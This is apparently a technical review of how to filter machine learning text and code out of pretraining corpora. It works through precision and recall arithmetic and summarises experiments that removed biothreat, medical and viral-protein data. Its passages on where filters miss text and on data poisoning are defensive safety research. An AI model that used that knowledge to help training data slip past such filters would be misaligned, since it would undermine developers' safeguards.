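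It makes sense to decide whether to remove a whole repository or only some of its files based on the project's purpose. The developer could delete machine learning frameworks and research repositories, starting from a list of well-known ones, and remove only the machine learning files from other projects. For example, the filter would remove a photo-editing program's face-recognition module but keep the code for its menus. The filter could also remove helper files that only the flagged files use.

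Most machine learning repositories are small, which makes it easier to decide whether to delete them. Idowu and colleagues classified a random sample of 100 and found 41 experiments, 31 educational projects, 15 tutorials, 12 research projects and 10 libraries (some fitted more than one type). Deleting a student's homework repository removes little of value besides the machine learning code. Their sample probably understates the share of research projects, though, because they selected projects using TensorFlow or scikit-learn, while 78% of the larger projects in Sens and colleagues' study used PyTorch.

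### Copies and pasted code

Removing a repository achieves little if the same code remains elsewhere. Official forks, which are copies made through GitHub, are easy to find because GitHub records them, but other copies are harder to identify. After removing the forks, Sens and colleagues still found a significant number of duplicates by looking for identical READMEs. Balla and colleagues removed 25,583 forks and then another 48,856 entries for repositories that the archive held more than once, for example after a change of name.

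Programmers also copy parts of projects. Sens and colleagues compared the code that defines models across their 2,928 projects, counting a match when two files shared a run of at least 100 tokens. They found that 58% of the projects shared code with another project, and these projects had an average of 18 files containing copied code. Much of the copied code came from a few sources. Model code from Microsoft's unilm repository appeared in 301 projects, and code from Hugging Face's transformers library appeared in 193.

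Because copying is concentrated in a few repositories, the developer can search the corpus for close matches to the main files of those repositories and remove them. Import checks can miss files that use a copied library, because a file may load the copy from a local folder under a new name. Adding those folder names to the project's list of machine learning libraries would fix many such cases.

Developers often remove near-duplicates from code before training. In one experiment, *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* used a version of The Stack v2 deduplicated with MinHash, which finds similar files by comparing short fingerprints of them. The filter should run before deduplication. Otherwise the one remaining copy might be in a repository with no README or manifest, and the evidence from the original project would be lost. All copies of a file should get the same decision, and someone should check the largest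 groups of copies by hand, since a single mistake there deletes a file from hundreds of projects.

Code on web pages is plentiful and useful for training, but it has no surrounding repository. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* uses only page labels to select the pages in its corpus that contain code, and reports results 14.3% better than those of the best comparable open dataset.

The scoring rule still works on some of this code. A complete training loop pasted into a tutorial scores 6 points for its training calls and loop, even without the import statements, so the filter removes it. If the conversion to plain text has lost the indentation, the Python parser fails. A text search would still find the training call, which scores 3 points, enough to send the snippet to the classifier.

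Shorter snippets are harder to detect. The code detector might give a score of zero to four lines that slowly raise the learning rate and then lower it, since they are only arithmetic on a variable called `lr`. In the paragraph above them, the writer may well explain that this schedule stopped a large training run from failing. The developer should therefore run the text classifier on the whole page and the code detector on each block of code, and remove the passage if either one flags it.

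## Precision, recall and the text a filter misses

A filter that combines the text and code detectors will still delete some harmless text and leave some machine learning in the corpus. The amounts depend on the prevalence p, the recall r and the false positive rate f. As in the earlier correction of a classifier's count, the filter removes a share pr + (1 − p)f of the corpus. Only the first part is machine learning, so:

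precision = pr ÷ (pr + (1 − p)f)

A hypothetical corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 1% of them from machine learning text, contains 150 billion tokens of machine learning text and 14.85 trillion tokens of other text. If the filter has the same error rates as in the earlier million-document example (a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1%), it removes 135 billion tokens of machine learning text and about 148 billion tokens of other text. Precision is again about 48%, and 15 billion tokens of machine learning text stay in the corpus.

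| Recall | False positive rate | Machine learning left in | Harmless text lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1% | 15 billion | 148 billion | 48% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.5 billion | 148 billion | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.1% | 15 billion | 15 billion | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1.5 billion | 15 billion | 91% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 1.5 billion | 1.5 trillion | 9% |

Raising recall to 0.99 cuts the target text the filter misses tenfold but hardly changes precision, which depends almost entirely on the false positive rate when the target is this rare. Achieving the results in the second and fourth rows requires a better classifier. A developer who only lowers the existing classifier's threshold will get results closer to the last row.

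The 148 billion harmless tokens lost are only 1% of the corpus, but most of them will come from neighbouring subjects such as statistics. By the earlier high estimate, a web corpus of this size would contain about 105 billion tokens of the supporting mathematics in tier 4, so a filter with a 1% false positive rate could remove all of it. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this when an overly aggressive threshold on their weapons filter mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology.

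The 15 billion leftover tokens are also a lot of text, comparable to all the machine learning papers on arXiv by the earlier estimates.

### Two filters with the same F1 score

Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of target documents than the corpus does. If half the test documents were about machine learning, the filter in the table's first row would have a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.94, the same F1 that Chen and colleagues' small classifier achieved on their synthetic documents. The filter's F1 would fall to 0.62 at a prevalence of 1% and to 0.15 at 0.1%.

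A second filter, with a recall of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 10%, would also have an F1 score of 0.94 on the balanced test. On the hypothetical corpus, it would leave in 3 billion tokens of machine learning text instead of 15 billion, but it would delete ten times as much harmless text. A developer can't tell the two filters apart by their F1 scores, and so needs to know recall and the false positive rate separately.

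Measured precision also depends on which harmless documents are in the test set. The biothreat blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues had a precision of 44% on a test set in which 36% of the documents were on target and many of the others closely resembled the target. Those figures imply that the blocklist wrongly flagged about 69% of the harmless test documents, yet it flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the pretraining corpus.

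The blocklist's precision on the corpus was probably much lower than 44%. At 44% precision, 3.7% of the pretraining documents would have been about the biology of potential weapons, which is hard to believe of text from the general web.

### Estimating recall from the text a filter kept

To find out what a filter missed, someone has to read documents that it kept. In the first row of the table, roughly one kept document in every thousand is about machine learning, assuming documents of equal length, so a reader who checks 1,000 will find one on average. Finding one is consistent with a recall anywhere from 62% to more than 99%. Finding ten in 10,000 would narrow the range to between 83% and 95%.

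Reading by score is more efficient, since most of the missed documents probably scored just below the threshold. Say the developer splits the kept text in two and samples each part separately:

| Score | Size | Documents read | Machine learning found | Estimated tokens missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 147 billion tokens | 1,000 | 80 | 11.8 billion |
| Below 0.1 | 14.6 trillion tokens | 5,000 | 1 | 2.9 billion |

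The filter removed 135 billion tokens of machine learning text and missed an estimated 14.7 billion, so recall is 135 ÷ 149.7, or 90%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the bottom row. With one find in 5,000, that row could contain almost no missed text or 16 billion missed tokens, which would lower recall to 83%.

If a language model reads the kept text and wrongly labels one in a thousand harmless documents as machine learning, it will double the apparent number of misses at these rates. People should therefore check every document it flags.

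An easier check uses documents whose subject is already known. The developer could collect copies of arXiv papers from ordinary websites, tutorials from well-known courses and tagged forum threads, then count how many of each the filter catches. This gives a separate recall for each kind of document, so the developer would quickly see if, for example, the filter misses most forum threads. It doesn't measure recall on kinds of text that nobody thought to collect.

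### Moving the threshold

Score thresholds from different classifiers are not directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents that scored above 0.0105, while Chen and colleagues reported their main results at a threshold of 0.939. Rathi and Radford instead set their thresholds by the share of the corpus removed, which makes different classifiers easier to compare.

They varied that share from 3% to 50% of all tokens, once with the token classifier and once with the document classifier, and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered corpus. They then measured each model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) on medical and biology papers. A good filter raises the loss on medicine but leaves it unchanged on biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep.

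For the same loss on medicine, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology than document filtering, so it removed as much medical knowledge with less damage to a related field. This is because a document filter must keep or delete a whole document. If a 2,000-token article about data centres includes 200 tokens on how to split a training run across chips, it has to delete the 1,800 harmless tokens or keep the 200, whereas a token filter can remove only the 200.

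This is encouraging for web pages and books that cover several subjects, but it may not hold for code. Rathi and Radford tested only prose, and a program with its key lines hidden may be useless as training data.

Their sweep also tested trading precision for recall. As the models got larger, heavier filtering came closer to the ideal of high loss on medicine and low loss elsewhere. But at any size, it also made the models worse at everything.

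Rathi and Radford's explanation for the result is that heavy filtering removes almost all medical text but leaves a fair amount of everything else, which is enough for a large model to learn the other subjects. They conclude that even a poor classifier can make an effective filter if the developer has enough compute. However, they tested this by changing the threshold of their best classifier, so their conclusion about poor classifiers is an extrapolation.

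There is also some evidence that discarding text can make large models worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared unfiltered Common Crawl text with versions that had passed through standard quality filters, which kept between 13% and 50% of it. With a large enough model and enough training steps, the unfiltered text gave better results than every filtered version. If even text that developers normally throw away is useful to a large model, then deleting half a corpus to remove a subject that makes up 1% of it seems to waste a lot of useful training data. The loss matters less for a developer with more text than the training run can use, since other text can replace what the filter removed.

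Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the same trade-off with subject labels instead of a threshold. They trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. A strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment articles, which were likely to contain more biology.

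They expressed the damage as a compute penalty, where 95% means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 95% less training compute.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% |

The negative figures mean the models improved, because the freed compute went to more text about other subjects. The strict filter gained one percentage point on biology but severely damaged the models' knowledge of neighbouring sciences. Cutting at tier 4 instead of tier 3 would be a similar choice for machine learning, though mathematics and statistics might contribute more to research ability than chemistry articles do to a model's knowledge of biology.

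### Wrong labels

Rathi and Radford also made their classifier worse on purpose. Their best version disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped a random share of its decisions, so that some medical tokens stayed in and some harmless ones came out, then trained models of several sizes on the result. If the classifier's error rate is e and the share of flipped decisions is q, the new error rate is:

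e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

Flipping one decision in ten therefore raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

The effect of classifier errors was measured as a compute slowdown, meaning how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one on medical text. The slowdown fell steeply with the first additional errors and then levelled off, so improving a good classifier matters much more than improving a bad one.

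Random flips only crudely imitate real mistakes. They leave scattered medical words all over the corpus, while a real classifier tends to miss whole kinds of document, such as forum threads or badly converted PDFs. A model probably learns more from a complete thread than from the same number of scattered words, so the experiment likely understates the harm.

In another test, Rathi and Radford compared the classifiers they had built, setting each to remove exactly 20% of tokens. The more accurate classifiers filtered better. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, but the two results are compatible because Rathi and Radford measured accuracy on real web text instead of synthetic documents.

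A classifier can sometimes be more accurate than its training labels. Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier on top of a model with 13 million parameters, had it label new text, and trained a stronger classifier on those labels. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when the labels were for tokens, but did consistently worse when they were for whole documents. This is another reason to prefer a token classifier for machine learning text, where annotators will often disagree about the border between tiers 3 and 4.

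### Training with half the labels missing

Shilov and colleagues tested how much missed text matters by trying to train a small model that knew no Spanish. They used a corpus of simple children's stories in English and Spanish, in which they knew the label of every document, and left in a chosen share of the Spanish as if a filter had missed it. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a little remained, and a filter that caught 99% of the Spanish did noticeably worse than a perfect one.

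This result is weaker evidence against filtering than it seems, because the corpus was unusual. Going by the reported token counts, about 60% of it was Spanish, so the 1% of Spanish text that the filter missed still made up about 1.5% of what was left. In the hypothetical 15-trillion-token corpus, machine learning text makes up less than 1.5% before filtering and 0.1% afterwards.

Shilov and colleagues proposed making missed text less harmful by keeping the target subject in a small reserved part of the network, which the developer sets to zero after training. When the target was Spanish, text labelled as Spanish could update only the reserved part, while unlabelled text could update the whole network. Unlabelled Spanish still mostly updated the reserved part, presumably because that part was already handling Spanish. In one run, the rest of the model learned only as much from 144 million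 tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects, each with its own removable module. Their corpus of web text, papers and code included virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each making up 0.25% of the tokens. In one experiment with 400-million-parameter models, they hid half of the labels. The filter treated all unlabelled text as harmless, so it behaved like a filter with 50% recall and no false positives.

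Each model's score was its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would have produced the same loss. A ratio of 1 on virology would mean that the filter had no effect on the model's loss there.

| Method | Four target subjects (lower is better) | Everything else (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Modular training | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Filtering half of the target text therefore did little, while modular training removed much more with a small loss elsewhere. A ratio of zero is unrealistic because a model can predict much of a virology paper from general patterns of English. In a simpler experiment on children's stories, where no labels were missing, filtering still left a ratio of 0.78 on the removed topics.

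These models are the closest match to the machine learning case in how much text remained after filtering. Each subject made up roughly 0.12% of the corpus, about the same share as the leftover machine learning in the hypothetical corpus. But the filter had missed half of each subject instead of a tenth. Roland and colleagues also measured only loss, and they say it is unclear whether a direct test would support their explanation for the modular advantage.

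The method spares developers from having to decide whether to keep or remove each doubtful document. Clear examples from tiers 1 to 3 would go to a machine learning module, and a paper on the border with tier 4 could go into the training data unlabeled. But the finished model would contain the research knowledge until someone deleted the module, so the method does not limit the company's own research.

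### Whether missed text matters by volume or by content

Recall counts tokens or documents, but a learner can get far more from some documents than from others. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents about training large models, 990 mention a method in passing and are worth 1 point each to a learner, while 10 are thorough surveys worth 100 points each, for a total of 1,990. Two filters each catch 900 of the documents, a recall of 90%. The first misses 100 passing mentions and removes 95% of the points, while the second misses all 10 surveys and 90 passing mentions and removes only 45%.

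The first outcome seems more likely for English text, because a survey is full of technical terms and should get a very high score. Most documents just under the threshold will say little about machine learning. Some exceptions would be serious, such as a survey in a language the classifier handles badly, or a forum thread that gives practical advice in everyday words.

A filter is less likely to remove every explanation of a method if the corpus contains many of them. If 500 documents explain a method and the filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, 5 will survive on average, and the chance that none does is under 1%. If only 3 documents explain it, the filter has a 97% chance of removing them all. A filter should therefore be much better at removing recent or obscure techniques than at removing the basic design of a transformer. Real misses aren't independent, since copies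 of the same page tend to get the same score, but the general pattern should hold.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the amount of text a filter misses matters. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found that below a certain share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after extensive training, but above that share it memorised them rapidly. The critical share depended on the size of the model, so an amount of leftover text that is harmless for one model could be enough for a larger one to learn from.

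Biographies are an extreme case, since knowing one person's birthplace doesn't help with the next person's. But machine learning methods build on each other and on mathematics that would stay in the corpus. None of these experiments tested whether a model could work out a good deal from one clear explanation or would need to see the same method many times.

A fairly small experiment could test whether a model learns more about machine learning from the surveys a filter misses than from the passing mentions it misses. A developer would train one model on the filtered corpus, a second on that corpus plus 10 million tokens of surveys, and a third on that corpus plus 10 million tokens of passing mentions. If the second model did much better than the third on questions about machine learning, the developer should put more effort into finding surveys and less into raising overall recall.

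### Larger models and small leftovers

Shilov and colleagues suspect that much larger models could learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses, as do Rathi and Radford. In the experiments so far, filtering has instead become more effective as models grew, but the largest had only a few billion parameters. Rathi and Radford think the trend could reverse at some larger size.

Shilov and colleagues argue indirectly from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a corpus to change how a model behaves. The number of documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models and corpora grow. If ordinary knowledge works the same way, the absolute amount of missed text matters more than its share, and larger models need more accurate filters. The comparison is loose because attackers design their documents to have the largest possible effect, whereas the tutorials a filter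 misses were not written to evade it.

The absolute amount of missed text is a reason to take the worry seriously. Even with a recall of 0.99, 1.5 billion tokens of machine learning text would remain in the hypothetical corpus. By comparison, Roland and colleagues' unfiltered models with 800 million parameters learned virology mainly from about 40 million tokens of papers. With a recall of 0.9, 15 billion tokens would remain, four times as many as in the Wikipedia corpus on which Shilov and colleagues trained.

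## What happened to models trained without biothreat or medical text

A filter is useful only if the model trained on the remaining text is worse at the removed subject (the forget domain) and still good at everything else (the retain domain). Five research groups have tested this by training models from scratch with and without text on a subject. In all five experiments, filtering lowered performance on the forget domain, though by widely varying amounts, and did little or no damage to the retain domain.

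### The five experiments

Four of the groups trained language models. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on biology related to weapons, and Chen and colleagues removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Roland and colleagues removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

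Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) worked with proteins instead of text in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and the model learns by guessing hidden letters. The researchers chose viral proteins as the forget domain. Databases record which organism each protein comes from, so they could filter without a text classifier and its errors.

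| Study | Forget domain | Parameters | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | 8.42% of pretraining documents; 4.96% or 9.36% of midtraining documents |
| Chen and colleagues | Four kinds of weapons | One "medium" size | Not reported |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 61 million to 1.8 billion | About 18% of web documents, with the document filter |
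| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 50 million to 5 billion | About 0.25% of tokens for each subject |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | 0.11% to 4.77% of protein sequences |

Within each study, the filtered and unfiltered models had the same size and roughly the same amount of training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. In pretraining, their main filters removed every document with at least two blocklist terms, without checking them with the classifier. For midtraining, they tried the blocklist alone, which removed 9.36% of documents, and the blocklist followed by the classifier, which removed 4.96%. In the second version, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared,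 so that the training data would still contain a normal amount of science.

Models this small learn little about specialised subjects, and a filter can't remove what the unfiltered model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues therefore put an unusually large share of science into their midtraining data, and stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the biothreat questions right. Rathi and Radford trained on web pages selected for educational value because even their largest models did poorly on medical questions when trained on ordinary web text.

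### Exam scores

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on the biology questions in WMDP, which cover topics such as virology and genetic engineering that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest option scores 46%. To reduce the effect of such shortcuts, they dropped the 405 questions, out of 1,273, that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone.

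The researchers also used a harder version of the test, in which the model is given the question without the list of options, and they check which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability. The table gives the scores on both versions, the score on MMLU (a test of academic and professional knowledge), and the average over four general tests, including MMLU.

| Filter | Biothreat, multiple choice | Biothreat, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
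|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, filtering lowered the score to about chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models stayed 9 or 10 points above chance, which may reflect both leftover knowledge and skill at guessing. The two are hard to separate because guessing well from the options apparently also takes some knowledge of the subject. On the 405 dropped questions, the blocklist lowered the score from 73% to 49%, a larger fall than on the questions that remained.

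The filtered models might have scored badly only because their training data contained fewer biology exams, which left them less familiar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the risky biology removed. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

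They also tried adding false information on top of filtering. They had a Claude model rewrite the risky papers with incorrect biology, then mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and training a filtered model further on the false papers often raised its score. They suspect that even incorrect biology made the model familiar enough with the subject's concepts to guess better.

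O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to scramble its internal response to harmful text. Both methods worked. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice test, and filtering did slightly better when the answer options were hidden. Circuit breaking needs no new pretraining run, so a developer who only wanted to lower test scores would have little reason to filter. The main advantage of filtering is that it takes far more training to undo.

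### Why 33.7% to 30.8% is a reduction of a third

The filter that Chen and colleagues chose lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction. They count only the accuracy above the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

1 − (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

This is a reasonable way to count. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its accuracy is then:

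accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

An accuracy of 33.7% means that the unfiltered model can answer 11.6% of the questions without guessing, and 30.8% means that the filtered model can answer 7.7%. Filtering removed a third of this ability, which was already small. On a test of 100 questions, the filtered model would lose about four of these answers but only about three marks, because it would guess some of them correctly. On the biology questions at least, always picking the longest option would score higher than either model.

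The drop is probably real. If the reported margins of 0.4 points are standard errors, the reduction is between about 22% and 44%. But the drop is small enough that an unfiltered model with slightly less training might have scored about the same.

By the same calculation, filtering with the blocklist alone removed 42% of the above-chance multiple-choice score in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, and adding the classifier in midtraining raised this to 50%. Without filtering, their models scored 18 points above chance rather than 9, so these percentages represent a larger loss of knowledge.

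Rathi and Radford got the largest effect on exams, with medical scores near chance. They also had their largest models answer health questions that people commonly search for, and used Claude to grade the answers. After token filtering, the answers were correct 10 to 20 times less often, while document filtering had a milder effect. The models still produced medical words but almost always misused them. One answer stated that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another gave heart disease as a possible cause of dry lips.

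### Compute slowdown

Exam scores can't fall much below chance, so they can't distinguish a model that knows very little from one that knows nothing, but loss can keep rising as a model gets worse. Rathi and Radford plotted loss on medical papers against training compute for unfiltered models of several sizes, then read off how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to match each filtered one. For the largest models, this compute slowdown was about 30 times after document filtering and more than 7,000 times after token removal.

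Model sizes make these figures easier to understand. The training data grew in proportion to the model, so training compute grew with the square of model size. A slowdown of s therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model that is √s times smaller:

document filtering: 1.8 billion ÷ √30 ≈ 330 million parameters

token removal: 1.8 billion ÷ √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters

The smallest model in the comparison had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extrapolating beyond the model sizes tested. Reading it as "very large" would be safer than treating it as a precise number.

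Loss is also biased in favor of token filtering, because it measures how well the model predicts medical words, which the method stops it from learning to do. Rathi and Radford point out this bias, and included the exams and written answers partly to correct for it. Token filtering still did better than document filtering on some of those tests, but by far less than the factor of 230 between the two slowdowns.

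Roland and colleagues' compute ratio is roughly the inverse of this measure, so their ratio of 0.78 after filtering topics out of children's stories means a slowdown of only about 1.3 times. The measures differ somewhat, since theirs compares a filtered model with earlier points in the training of one unfiltered model, whereas the medical figures compare it with smaller finished models. The difference in subject probably matters more. One of the removed topics was alien encounters, and a story about aliens uses mostly the same words and sentences as any other children's story, so a model can learn nearly all of that from the stories that remain.

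Medicine is different because much of its vocabulary and many of its facts appear mainly in medical text. The slowdown therefore depends on both how well the filter works and how much a model can learn about the subject from the remaining text.

### Performance outside the removed subject

Filtering did little damage to other abilities, and the damage was mostly in subjects closely related to the one removed. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, using the blocklist alone lowered MMLU scores by 1.7 points, but adding the classifier in midtraining reduced the loss to 0.1 points. MMLU includes some biology and virology, so part of the 1.7-point drop may be intended.

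The rise in the filtered models' general average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score went from 47% to 54%. Removing biology text is unlikely to make a model better at this. LAMBADA scores also changed by 8 to 10 points when the models were trained further on multiple-choice questions, so the test seems sensitive to small changes in training.

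Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology at the threshold they chose, though the mathematics results were noisy. Rathi and Radford found slightly worse performance in biology and no decline in other sciences or the humanities. Roland and colleagues' filtered 800-million-parameter models averaged a compute ratio of 0.99 on general text, almost the same as with no filtering.

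Leaving viral proteins out of the training data changed the protein models' loss on non-viral proteins by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. It helped on one task, predicting which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the protein folds. The filtered models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters were more than half a percentage point better at this on non-viral proteins.

A model trained without text on a subject might also be harder to control when someone asks about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their finished models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering learned the task badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

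The token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford attribute this to the models having learned to recognise text unlike their training data, which does little to help them distinguish one kind of unfamiliar text from another. A developer could probably train a model without machine learning knowledge to decline machine learning questions in general. Training it to help with a student's homework (tier 3) but decline questions about large training runs (tier 1) would be harder.

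### Lisp, the nearest test on code

Lisp is the only programming subject in these experiments. Roland and colleagues chose it to represent a rare or private codebase. The training data for their 800-million-parameter models included 40 million tokens of Lisp and 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages, and the filter removed only the Lisp.

Their main forget scores average Lisp with the academic subjects. In the runs at different sizes, they kept virology and removed Lisp, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and the average score on those three fell further behind the unfiltered model's as the models grew. The average does not show whether Lisp dropped as much as the other two or dropped little while cybersecurity and nuclear physics dropped a lot.

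The model might struggle with Lisp because it can't learn the language's unusual syntax, with its nested brackets and function names placed before their inputs, from Python. But it might still do well, because a sorting routine follows the same steps in any language, and the model had 60 times as much other code from which to learn them.

Even a clear result for Lisp would be only weak evidence about filtering machine learning code. File labels identify a language almost perfectly, whereas the detectors described earlier have trouble with a neural network written in plain C. Removing Lisp also removes a whole grammar, but most machine learning code is in Python. Other Python code would stay in the corpus, so the filtered model could still write loops, handle arrays and fix errors.

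A closer test would remove one kind of program from a code corpus but keep all the programming languages. For example, a developer could delete all database engines, train a model on the remaining code, and ask it to write a database engine. If the model wrote a working one by combining what it had learned about files, sorting and search trees, then removing machine learning code would probably do little to stop a model from writing a training loop.

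### Why the effect grows with model size

Three of the studies trained models of several sizes, and in all three, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues give the most detailed figures. The table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins, which made up 0.88% of the sequences. The mutation score is the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of changing a protein, with 1 indicating a perfect ranking.

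| Parameters | Added loss on viral proteins (nats) | Change in mutation score on viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

An added loss of 0.173 nats means the filtered model typically gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability than the unfiltered model does (1 − e^−0.173). At the smallest model size, the difference is 0.6%.

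The filtered models improved on viral proteins as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered models. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered models, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered models.

The same thing happens in language models, and Roland and colleagues suggest this is because a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning general patterns of language, which it can get from other text. A larger model has already learned most of those patterns, so more of its improvement on cybersecurity papers has to come from training on such papers.

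A simplified formula shows how this produces ever larger slowdowns. Suppose that, on the forget domain, the unfiltered model's loss falls with training compute C in proportion to C^−a, and the filtered model's loss falls more slowly, in proportion to C^−b. An unfiltered model would reach the filtered model's loss with an amount of compute proportional to C^(b/a). Dividing C by that amount gives:

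compute slowdown ∝ C^(1 − b/a)

If b is half of a, multiplying the compute by 100 multiplies the slowdown by 10. If b equals a, the slowdown stays constant. Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for filtered models on medical text, which fits their result that filtering became more effective with each increase in model size.

In the two language model studies, larger models also had more training data, so the larger unfiltered models were trained on more text from the forget domain. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model size on the same set of about 315 billion tokens, and the effect still grew with size, so increasing model size alone can be enough to strengthen it. The effect also grew with longer training. With their broadest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, the added loss at 650 million parameters rose from 0.058 nats after 25,000 training steps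 to 0.147 after 150,000.

This is fairly good evidence for a trend, at least up to a few billion parameters. Its main weakness is the small number of runs. Maiwald and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and filter, and Roland and colleagues did the same at 2 billion parameters and above. O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each report only one model size. None of the models was large enough to test whether the trend eventually reverses.

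### Which results carry over to machine learning

Earlier estimates put machine learning at around 1% of a typical training mixture, which is more than any one of Roland and colleagues' subjects but less than the share of documents that the biothreat blocklist removed. The experiments suggest that a developer could replace that much text with other text and hardly change abilities far from the filtered subject, such as writing prose or answering history questions.

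The absolute amounts are much larger. The filter missed 15 billion tokens in the earlier hypothetical corpus, almost as many as Roland and colleagues used across all subjects to train their 800-million-parameter models.

A small part of what a filter removes may account for most of its effect. Maiwald and colleagues found that, at 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many proteins made the added loss only 1.6 times larger. Retroviruses accounted for about 77% of the added loss in their largest model trained without viral proteins, and the unfiltered models had predicted that family better than any other. Predictions for influenza hardly changed, probably because the unfiltered models were not very good at it to begin with.

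Similarly, a machine learning filter might mostly reduce the model's knowledge of a few topics it would otherwise know well. That would be a problem if those were the topics covered in popular tutorials, since someone who wants to speed up AI research needs the obscure material on large training runs.

Narrower filters in the protein experiments also mainly affected the viral families they removed. Knowledge of one viral family doesn't help much with another. Knowledge probably transfers more between areas of machine learning, because a model can learn a good deal about training a language model from a paper on training an image classifier. Removing only tier 1 would therefore leave the model with more useful knowledge than the protein results suggest.

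### Facts and skills

The exams in these experiments mostly test factual knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues think is why filtering worked. They contrast their results with attempts to make models less toxic by removing toxic text, which sometimes left the models easier to trick into bad behaviour. They hypothesize that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but fails on general tendencies, which a model can pick up anywhere.

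AI research requires both precise knowledge and general skills. A filter could plausibly remove precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, such as the best way to split a particular model across thousands of chips. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis implies that filtering should affect skills such as debugging much less, because a model can also learn them from other fields.

The protein models provide a rough comparison. At the two largest sizes, filtering harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of viral protein stability. Maiwald and colleagues say this fits the idea that some kinds of prediction transfer better from other proteins. Stability depends on physics that all proteins share, so a model can learn it without training on viral proteins. Likewise, removing viral proteins from the largest model's training data made it only 2.8 percentage points less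 precise at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch.

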